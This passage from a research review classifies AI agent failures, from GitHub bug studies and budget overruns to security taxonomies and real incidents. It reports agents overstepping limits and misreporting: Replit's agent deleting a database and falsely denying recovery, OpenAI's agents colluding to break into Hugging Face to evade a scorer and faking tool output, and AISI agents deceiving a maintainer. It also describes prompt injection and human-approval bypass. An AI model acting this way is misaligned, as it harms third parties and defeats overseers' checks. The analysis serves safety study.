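Li and colleagues also cross the five stages with the six capabilities to make a grid. One cell, actuation during execution, holds 771 of the 1,189 GitHub episodes with complete labels (64.8%), compared with 14.1% of the literature records. It covers tool calls, commands, file operations and running code. Li and colleagues call it the "main practical bottleneck".

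In this cell, 61% of the episodes are non-agentic and 39% are agentic, although that phrase could suggest that agents are bad at carrying out actions. External API or tool failures make up 41% of the cell, and tool misuse makes up 20%. That 41% is about 316 of the cell's 771 episodes, so practically every external API failure on GitHub must be in this cell. For these episodes, the stage and capability codes therefore add nothing to the failure type, and the capability code may mislead. If a weather service goes offline, for example, the failure is counted under the agent's capacity to act even though the agent did nothing wrong.

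The responsibility code is more useful here. The researchers looked at 50 episodes and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of these 17 failures were labelled non-agentic, and all ten had been fixed outside the agent. Of the seven labelled agentic, four were fixed in the agent itself and three by changing the configuration, the framework or the documentation. The sample is small, and an annotator who can see the fix may let it influence the label. Still, a developer who assumed that every failure in the cell was a problem with the agent would often have looked for the fix in the wrong place.

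### Visibility and frequency

Li and colleagues argue that the percentages reflect what is visible in each source, not failure rates in deployed agents. They therefore warn against concluding that researchers study planning while real agents break on tools. A broken connection is more likely to show up in a public issue than a poor decision inside the agent. Researchers also select which failures to report in papers, and may choose one because it is interesting.

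The researchers tested whether the contrast was an accident of their sample. Episodes from the same repository tend to resemble each other, so they used a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole repositories and whole papers at random and recalculating the gap. For the largest cell, the gap was 50.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 43.3 to 58.7. The gap for the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 points when they gave repositories different weights, capped the number of episodes from each, left out the ten largest, left out each repository in turn, and collapsed repeated mentions. It was 47.2 points when they restricted the papers to 22 empirical studies of LLM agents, so the gap isn't due to older or more theoretical papers.

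These checks make it very unlikely that a few noisy projects produced the contrast, but they cannot detect failures that nobody reported, as the paper acknowledges.

The search phrases and the labelling rule may also have inflated the share of execution failures. Search words such as "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash" favour reports of things that broke while running. The share ranged from 51% to 89% across the four families of search phrases, so it depends heavily on the search, although it was always well above the papers' 30.7%. The labelling rule's fallback was to code the stage where a failure first became visible. If a bad plan led to a failed command and the user posted only the error message, the episode would be labelled an execution failure.

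### Faults in the surrounding software

Shah and colleagues began by selecting projects instead of searching for words about failure. They looked for GitHub repositories associated with "AI agents" that were active in June 2025, and kept those written in Python with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 issues. After a manual check, 40 remained. Keyword filters and then GPT-4.1 removed items that did not concern bugs, which left 13,602 closed issues and merged pull requests. The researchers drew a random sample of 385 from these, in proportion to project type: 234 from frameworks for building agents, 75 from libraries, 39 from tools and 37 from finished applications.

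Two of the researchers applied grounded theory to the sample in batches of 25, using error logs, discussions and fixes. They met after each batch to settle disagreements. The resulting taxonomy has 34 fault types in 14 categories, under the four component groups mentioned earlier.

| Group | Faults | Largest category | An example from that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72) | MetaGPT would not install because file paths were too long |
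| Reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the model (48) | AutoGen reported the wrong token usage for GPT-4o |
| Context and memory | 67 | Input interpretation (59) | Langflow could not download projects with Cyrillic file names |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Resource interaction (21) | A search in Agno failed because of a wrong database setting |

Traces are least likely to contain faults from the largest group. Many of these faults stop an agent from starting. Others are in the documentation, such as a wrong installation command in the instructions for Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser. The name "Reasoning and control" is slightly misleading, since more than half of that group's faults concern the connection to the model's provider: wrong settings, outdated requests, and miscounted tokens (the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge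 for use).

The two GitHub studies report very different shares of tool problems. External tool failures and tool misuse together make up 41% of Li and colleagues' episodes, while the whole tools group makes up 17% of the faults that Shah and colleagues counted. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues excluded ordinary software defects without agentic behaviour, which would often include failed installations, whereas Shah and colleagues kept such faults as long as they occurred in an agent project.

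They also kept only closed issues and merged changes, because a completed repair gives good evidence of the cause. This excludes failures that nobody knew how to repair. The filters also removed reports that developers could not reproduce, which is a serious loss for agents because their behaviour varies from run to run. Developers could easily fail to reproduce a failure that happens once in twenty attempts.

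### Symptoms, root causes and the links between them

Each fault in the sample was also assigned one of 12 symptoms and one of 12 root causes. The most common symptoms were data and validation errors (22.7%), runtime errors that halted the agent's work (19.3%) and unhandled exceptions, which crash the program because no code deals with them (12.8%). The printed counts add up to less than 385, with 370 faults in the four groups, 352 symptoms and 361 root causes. The percentages are based on these smaller totals.

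Four root causes account for three quarters of the cases:

- *Data schema mismatches* (28.0%): one component produces data in a form that the next does not accept.
- *Dependency drift* (21.9%): a library that the agent needs changes or stops fitting the user's machine. CrewAI would not install on Windows because it relied on a library that doesn't support Windows.
- *State management complexity* (14.1%): components disagree about what the agent has done or knows so far.
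- *Model interface instability* (11.6%): the provider changes how programs must address the model. After one update to OpenAI's client software, AutoGen's requests failed because they contained a setting that the new version no longer accepted.

The AutoGen case could also pass for dependency drift, since the client software is a library on which AutoGen depends.

To find links, the researchers used *association rules*, which measure how often two labels occur together. The confidence of a rule is the share of cases with the first label that also have the second. These are some of the highest values:

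| If the label is | it comes with | in | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation error (symptom) | Dependency drift (cause) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Build error (symptom) | Dependency drift (cause) | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Agent behaviour anomaly (symptom) | State management complexity (cause) | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Exception handling failure (fault) | Unhandled exception (symptom) | 18 of 27 | 67% |
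| Agent step execution error (fault) | Runtime execution error (symptom) | 11 of 26 | 42% |

Some of these links are almost true by definition, such as the one between faults in handling exceptions and unhandled exceptions. The third row is more informative. Half the cases in which agents repeated themselves, broke their role or lost track of what they were doing involved a state management problem, compared with 14% of the whole sample. The estimate of half is rough, though, because it is based on only 24 cases.

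Such a rule is less reliable for inferring the fault from the symptom. Two thirds of exception handling failures showed up as unhandled exceptions, but only 40% of the 45 unhandled exceptions came from that fault. A developer who guesses this fault from an unhandled exception will be wrong more often than right. Runtime errors are even harder to trace because they come from many kinds of fault.

Shah and colleagues describe the rules as patterns of propagation from one component to another. But the rules contain only labels that the same two people gave to the same fault, not the order of events, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the rules do not establish causes.

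A survey of 145 developers gives the taxonomy some outside support. They rated the relevance of its fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and about 84% thought it broadly matched their experience. Among the rest, one respondent wanted a category for output that "looks correct but is logically wrong", which would include agents reporting success when the code they wrote doesn't compile. Others wanted one for breakdowns between agents. People reading traces had already found both kinds of failure. Several respondents also described agents that kept calling services after they had solved the task.

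### The cost of runaway runs

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), by an independent researcher, catalogues the last complaint. It collects 63 confirmed reports of agents that overran their budgets, dated from 2023 to April 2026, from projects with at least 1,000 stars. Another 47 entries are supporting evidence, mostly cases where maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken, or where users asked for one.

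Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's sorting by mechanism, but they account for only 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 concern costs that users could not properly see. Wrong token counts, such as those in AutoGen that Shah and colleagues classed as a fault in the model connection, can hide costs in this way. Further groups cover text that grows with every step (13), frameworks with no working budget control (12) and several agents drawing on one budget at once (11). These counts are approximate, because a second rater agreed only moderately on the mechanisms (kappa 0.44). They also mix incidents with feature requests, so they don't show how many of the 63 overruns were loops.

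The largest documented loss is about $2,150, reported by a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had got stuck while compacting (shortening) its conversation history to make room. Cost, like other harms, needs its own measure because a run can overspend and still complete its task.

Limiting an agent's steps is a poor way to limit its cost, because an agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first call contains 2,000 tokens and the fiftieth contains 100,000. Together, the 50 calls contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. Doubling the steps would almost quadruple the cost, unless the provider discounts repeated text. A single call can also be expensive. In one entry, a component that only observed the agent sent up to two million tokens at once.

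Khan ran a retry loop in three frameworks that limit the number of steps or turns. Spending went far over a fixed cap, reaching 1,395% of it in the worst case. The cap was about half a cent, so a few calls were enough to exceed it, and the percentage is a poor guide to overspending on ordinary budgets. Tools that tracked spending did better, but they checked it only after each call returned, so they allowed one call too many.

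Even a sensible check can fail when an agent delegates work. In another of Khan's experiments, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each needed to make a call that cost 23. Each sub-agent checked the budget before any of the others had recorded its spending, then went ahead. In all 30 trials, they spent a total of 69. When the program made each sub-agent reserve its money before the next could check, only one call went through. Each sub-agent's trace, read alone, would have shown a correct check followed by a call within budget.

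Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, and so claims only that overruns recur across independent projects and does not estimate how common they are. A second search covered 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found candidate cases in 12, though only one person classified them. The catalogue contains no overrun that anyone stopped before a user had paid for it, but a user whose spending limit worked has little reason to open an issue.

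## How are failures caused by attackers classified?

An agent can overspend because of a bug, as in Khan's catalogue, or because an attacker makes it. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, call the deliberate version *resource exhaustion*. In their example, an attacker's prompt makes a system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times, which uses up the reviewer's quota with the model. They don't claim that anyone has done this. A taxonomy built from recorded runs or bug reports would leave this failure out until someone had observed it.

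A security taxonomy starts from what an attacker could achieve and works back to the ways of achieving it. It can include failures that no one has observed yet, because a bug's past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency. A bug that accidentally spoils one run in a million hardly matters, but an attacker who learns of it may be able to trigger it at will. The disadvantage is that a plausible entry may describe an attack that doesn't work or that no attacker would bother to carry out.

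### Microsoft's first version

Bryan and colleagues are on the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. They published version 1 of their taxonomy in April 2025. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. They interviewed outside agent developers and consulted teams across Microsoft. They tested existing systems, reviewed code and threat models (analyses of who might attack which part of a system), and talked to researchers about designs still in development.

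It isn't clear how much of version 1 came from observation. When Microsoft announced it, the company listed red-teaming of its own agents first among the methods. A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the post that introduced version 2, described version 1 as "largely forward-looking". The later description fits the entries better, since they illustrate each failure with an invented scenario rather than a real incident.

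Version 1 contains 27 failure modes in a grid:

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6, such as agent impersonation (a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one) | 4, such as organizational knowledge loss (staff can no longer do the work they gave to agents) |
| Existing | 10, such as memory poisoning (an attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory, and it follows them later) | 7, such as hallucinations |

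*Novel* failures are unique to agents, and many arise when several agents communicate. *Existing* failures also occur in other AI systems but become more likely or more harmful when the model can act. In one scenario, a user discussing a database record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. A chatbot could have misunderstood the same words without deleting anything.

Among existing failures, Bryan and colleagues worry most about *cross-domain prompt injection*, which most people call indirect prompt injection. An agent cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so it may obey an instruction that someone has placed in a document or email it reads. In direct prompt injection, attackers themselves give the model the instruction. Both are ways into a system, and the harm depends on what the agent does next. Bryan and colleagues note that cross-domain injection can lead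 to other failure modes, such as memory poisoning, which they list separately.

Bryan and colleagues divide failures into security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which typically harm users or society. This division nearly separates attacks from accidents. Suppose someone approves an agent's request to send an email when they should have refused. If an attacker wore them down with a flood of requests, the failure is *human-in-the-loop bypass*, under security. If the agent's message didn't mention who would receive the email, it is *insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent*, under safety.

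But *excessive agency* is classified under security, although its scenario has no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to the whole personnel system, fires the employee. The number of security entries is therefore not the number of ways to attack an agent.

Bryan and colleagues list possible effects for each novel failure, and all six novel security failures have the same six, from user harm to denial of service. The categories differ in how the attacker gets control, so they help a developer decide where to put a defence but not which losses to expect.

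### Seven added categories

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026 and gives four reasons. First, open-source agents had spread quickly. Within a week of the launch of one of them, OpenClaw, in January 2026, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and other credentials. Its marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual standard for connecting models to tools, and 99 entries for MCP-related software were added to the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities in 2025. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. Fourth, the red team had spent twelve months testing deployed agents.

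Microsoft doesn't match every new category to one of these developments, so the last column below is partly inference.

| Added category | What happens | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An attacker tampers with a plugin, prompt template or other outside component, and its text misdirects the agent | Plugin marketplaces and MCP |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task give the agent a different goal, without a full takeover of the agent | A distinction missing from version 1 |
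| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it lacks, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | Agents that delegate work to each other |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent | Computer-use agents |
| Session context contamination | Material that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later steps, though no single step sets off an alarm | Red-team tests |
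| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that agents place in connected tools and their descriptions | MCP |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works inside, such as its tools or its rules for requesting approval | Red-team tests |

Some of the seven are not new kinds of failure. Goal hijacking separates an attacker's aim from the method, while version 1 treated both together as agent compromise. The visual attack fits the definition of cross-domain injection by Bryan and colleagues, which includes any data source that an agent reads, such as a screen, although Microsoft argues that the attack has no meaningful precedent in version 1. A separate category is still useful to testers, because a filter that checks incoming text may not examine images. The list grew partly by dividing old categories more finely and partly by adding failures that had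 been missed.

### Frequencies without numbers

Microsoft reports that its testers exploited human-in-the-loop bypass most consistently, at "very high frequency". They observed cross-domain injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together, because one successful injection can plant an instruction that the agent carries into later sessions. In several tests, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

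These three frequent failures were all in the "existing" half of version 1. In its summary, Microsoft doesn't mention several of the novel failures, such as *agent provisioning poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the process that creates new agents. Microsoft also reports that testing falsified some of version 1's predictions, but doesn't identify them in the post. Knowing which predictions were wrong would help readers judge how far to trust a list of failures that nobody has yet seen.

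Microsoft gives no counts, so a reader can't tell what each frequency rating is measured against. Suppose the team tested 40 systems, 25 of which asked a person for approval, and bypassed the approval step in 20. The bypass rate would be 50% of all the systems or 80% of those with an approval step, and "very high frequency" could describe either. A reader also can't work out how much more common "very high" is than "high", how many attempts each success took, or whether a new defence has lowered the rate.

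Even exact counts would show only how often skilled testers succeeded at the things they chose to try, not the rate of real attacks. A successful test is still much better evidence than a scenario, because it shows that the failure can happen in at least one deployed system.

### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes top-ten lists of security risks. OWASP (2025) released the current Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and labelled it the 2026 edition. The descriptions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders. The last column gives the closest Microsoft categories, few of which match exactly.

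| OWASP risk | What happens | Closest Microsoft categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes the agent's goal | Cross-domain prompt injection, goal hijacking |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way | Excessive agency |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | Incorrect permissions, inter-agent trust escalation |
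| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or other component corrupts the agent | Agentic supply chain compromise, MCP or plugin abuse |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Insufficient isolation |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information steers later behaviour | Memory poisoning, session context contamination |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Agent impersonation |
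| 8. Cascading failures | One fault or false signal spreads through linked agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | Human-in-the-loop bypass |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and works against its owners | Agent compromise, excessive agency |

Experts chose these entries through consultation and review. OWASP credits more than 100 contributors, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) mentions hundreds of experts and thousands of comments. Neither announcement gives a formula for turning those comments into a ranking from one to ten, so the ranking is best read as the contributors' judgement of what matters most.

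Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are "not theoretical", but they name a case for only six of the ten, with none for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or trust exploitation. The named cases also vary in kind. The slides credit the example of unexpected code execution to Positive Security, a security firm, which suggests that it was a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack on a victim.

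The agreement between OWASP and Microsoft is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups overlap. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sat on OWASP's expert review board with Dan Jones, another member of the red team. Version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy also cites an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents as related work.

OWASP has since tried a stricter method on another list, its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on language models in general. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared the experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP explains that companies work hard to prevent injection, so few clean examples reach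 public databases.

That explanation is plausible, and Microsoft's testers found cross-domain injection to be the most reliable way into a system. But the low counts could also mean that the experts overestimate the risk, or that the people recording incidents classify them by the data stolen rather than by the injection that made the theft possible. The mismatch is reversed for misinformation (false but credible output), which is among the most common risks in the incident data but ranks only seventh on the list.

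### The same event under two lists

Sotiropoulos describes a case on Replit, a service where people build software with an agent's help. The agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. OWASP puts this case in its rogue agent category, which includes agents whose behaviour has drifted without an attacker.

Under Microsoft's version 1, the category for a deleted database depends on the reason for the deletion:

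- If the agent acted on something it had made up, it is a hallucination (existing, safety).
- If the agent had too much freedom and overstepped, it is excessive agency (existing, security).
- If the agent sacrificed old records to make room for new ones, it put its objective before safety (novel, safety).
- If an attacker had changed the agent's instructions, it is agent compromise (novel, security).

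The same deletion could therefore belong in any quarter of the grid. OWASP's category is easier to apply soon after an incident, when nobody knows why the agent acted as it did. Microsoft's categories are more useful for choosing a fix, if someone can find out the reason.

The lists also classify the same attack by different features. In the EchoLeak case, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without a click from the user. OWASP calls this goal hijack because the assistant's goal changed from summarising messages to sending them. Under version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy, it would be cross-domain prompt injection, a category based on how the instructions reached the assistant. Version 2 also has a category for goal hijacking.

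Li and colleagues and OWASP both use the term *tool misuse*, but they define it differently. Li and colleagues use it for a faulty call, whereas OWASP also applies it to technically correct calls that stay within the agent's permissions but do harm. If the supplier in the calendar example had planted an instruction to quote the whole entry, OWASP would classify the resulting email as tool misuse, even though the email tool worked as intended. The share of tool misuse on GitHub therefore doesn't show how common tool misuse, the second risk on OWASP's list, is in OWASP's sense.

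### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage has no general category in Microsoft's version 1 or in OWASP's agentic list. It usually appears as the result of another failure. In at least eight of the scenarios by Bryan and colleagues, someone receives data they should not have, and each of the eight belongs to a different failure mode, including incorrect permissions and memory poisoning. Their overview names "memory poisoning and theft", but the detailed entry defines only the poisoning.

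The harm from a leak depends largely on what leaks. The price note in the calendar run is *business data*, and nobody can take it back once the supplier has read it. The same applies to customers' personal data. *Sensitive information disclosure* is second on OWASP's list for LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the experts' view of this entry closely matches the incident record.

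*Credentials*, such as passwords and access tokens, give access to whoever holds them. If the calendar agent had emailed its password to the supplier, the supplier could have read or changed every appointment until the firm cancelled the password. OWASP puts leaked credentials under sensitive information disclosure in its LLM list, but under identity and privilege abuse in its agentic list. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which one agent accidentally passes a powerful token to another with fewer privileges. The second agent can then make a private code repository public. The token need not leave the system, so a check on outgoing messages would not catch the leak.

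The third kind is disclosure of the *system's own design*, including the names and inputs of its tools, the structure of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), how it stores memories, and when it asks a person for approval. Microsoft added a category for this in version 2 because the consequences are different for agents. When a chatbot reveals its prompt, the main damage is usually to the company's reputation. An agent's design also shows an attacker what the agent can do and where someone will check its actions.

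Attackers who know an agent's design can avoid much of the trial and error that may attract attention. For example, an attacker who knows that the calendar agent can email any guest without approval can concentrate on that action. Microsoft reports that many of its testers' most damaging attacks depended on such details, and that the testers often got them just by asking the agent. Keeping the design secret isn't enough, because a system that relies on secrecy becomes vulnerable as soon as one answer reveals its rules.

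OWASP has also widened its nearest category, though only in the LLM list. The 2026 edition renamed *system prompt leakage* to *hidden context exposure*, which covers any text not meant for users that an attacker can get the system to reveal, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The category dropped from seventh place to eighth, going by the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The low rank doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's testers. The LLM list covers chatbots as well as agents, and a design leak often causes harm through a later attack, which an incident database may well record as data theft.

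## How are serious real-world incidents classified?

Investigators of a real incident have to work backwards from the damage, whereas a red team that provokes a failure knows what it did to the agent. They rely on whatever records the companies involved have kept and agree to share, and this evidence varies widely. The best-known account of the database deletion on Replit rests largely on what one customer saw. After agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face, outside investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, but their account still differs from OpenAI's on what the agents were seeking.

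### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an entrepreneur named Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build a business application on top of a database of contacts. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells the story from Fortune's coverage. Lemkin had set limits on the agent, with the important ones in capital letters. The agent did well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also made up about 4,000 user records, and when Lemkin asked whether he could recover the deleted data, it wrongly told him that he couldn't.

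Lemkin's evidence was the agent's messages and the state of his database, which establish the deletion and the false answer but don't explain them. Sotiropoulos describes an invented maintenance task, which Huang doesn't mention. Huang writes that the agent made up the records to cover up the damage, but cites no log or reasoning showing this purpose. The agent might also have been producing test data or trying to refill a table the application needed.

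The agent's answer about recovery is just as ambiguous, because Lemkin would have read the same sentence in either of two cases. The agent may have found a working backup and contradicted its own evidence, or it may never have looked for one and presented a guess as a fact.

Huang explains the deletion as a permissions problem. Lemkin approved a task, but the safeguards checked single operations, and none looked alarming enough to stop the agent. This explanation is plausible and probably applies to many agents, but Huang reconstructed the incident without an execution trace. The account doesn't give the model's version, the order of the operations or the text the agent was working from when it deleted the records. Those details would help decide which of Microsoft's categories fits the deletion.

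### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI traces the break-in to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The agent has to bring back a "flag", a string that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model.

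OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July some of them began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It estimates about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in by combining login details that other people had left exposed with software flaws that nobody had yet fixed. By 13 July, they had taken control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code.

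#### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors that its staff didn't catch for some time, and says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them.

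According to the transcripts, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks within hours of setting up the message board. They held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get past this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up. This motive could not have been inferred from the damage alone.

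The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for the solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. METR's explanation fits the messages better, although agents also downloaded private test files, which could have served either purpose. The motive matters for classification because stealing an answer is cheating on a task, while studying the scorer to deceive it is an attack on the means of checking the agent's work.

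They also differ on whether the logs are reliable. People who label failures from traces normally assume that the agent can't alter them. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made a tool call return false output. These experiments were small and obvious, but the false output was in the transcripts that METR received, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means a narrower kind of manipulation, such as erasing earlier entries.

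#### What remains unknown

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. METR couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from removals marked in the text.

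The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the causes in training. OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also searched its past training runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing systems outside their task. In one run that contributed to the main model, such probing became more common as training went on.

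OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem before the attack. One internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made some repairs, and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

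A cataloguer could count this history as one incident that began in May, or as three separate incidents: the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, the attack on Hugging Face and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says the infrastructure attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Two weeks after OpenAI's first public statement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar incident. It had run agents on cybersecurity challenges 122 times between 25 and 28 July. By AISI's count, agents in ten of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In one case, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities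 to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI knows of no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this figure doesn't measure how often they misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI also named five factors that may have contributed. According to Out-Law, one was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Estimating a rate for deployed agents would require a sample of the tasks people actually give them, most of which don't involve breaking into anything, with the usual safeguards switched on.

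OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggest that settings can greatly affect how often a model compromises infrastructure. During ExploitGym, that rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the program and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own measurement on a different test from AISI's, so the same reduction can't be assumed for AISI's 8%.

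Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone aren't enough to rank the models, because the comparison depends on how many of the 122 runs each model had, and one run could supply several actions. AISI's blog post, as quoted by Cyber Daily, refers to one challenge, while its technical paper refers to two.

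### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies gave events like these a name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The document calls these systems "super intelligence" (SI) agents. The term indicates little about how capable they are, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

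In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limits in question may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The elements work as follows:

- *One or more agents*: the calendar agent would meet the agencies' description of an agent, although the practices are not mainly about such modest systems. Several agents can cause one incident together, as the 700 did.
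- *Significant*: the agencies set no threshold. They ask organisations to develop their own criteria and leave severity scores to future work, so two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether the same event counts.
- *Uninstructed*: neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, the agencies regard the action as instructed. They do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.
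- *Explicit or implicit limits*: the operator need not have written the rule down. AISI had given its agents no list of forbidden actions, but a cybersecurity exercise doesn't normally include deceiving a stranger who maintains a real project. ExploitGym's limit was explicit, since the instructions told each agent to use only one particular flaw.
- *Task scope or human oversight*: the action has to breach a limit on what the agent may do, or on people's ability to supervise it. An agent that stays within its limits and gets the answer wrong has not caused a control incident.

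The definition doesn't require harm. An incident can happen in development, evaluation or everyday use, whether or not it affects anyone outside. AISI's case therefore qualifies even though it seems to have harmed nobody. The agencies also define a *near-miss* as a case where a control incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but didn't occur. Eurasia Review instead calls AISI's case a "near miss" because the agents' attempts failed, even though the agents had already crossed the limits of their task. Two organisations that both promise to report near misses could thus report quite different events.

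The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from *cybersecurity incidents*, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a machine in a way it shouldn't, could cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident.

Of these elements, "uninstructed" requires the most evidence. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it could not have established from its own systems alone whether a person had directed the agents. The agents also gave each other assignments on the message board, and METR notes that the recipients may have understood these as instructions. The attack still meets the definition, because another agent is not the operator and neither report suggests that an outsider controlled any of the agents. But establishing this requires tracing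 the messages. The definition is therefore easier for a laboratory with full logs to apply than for a company that finds strange activity on its servers. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

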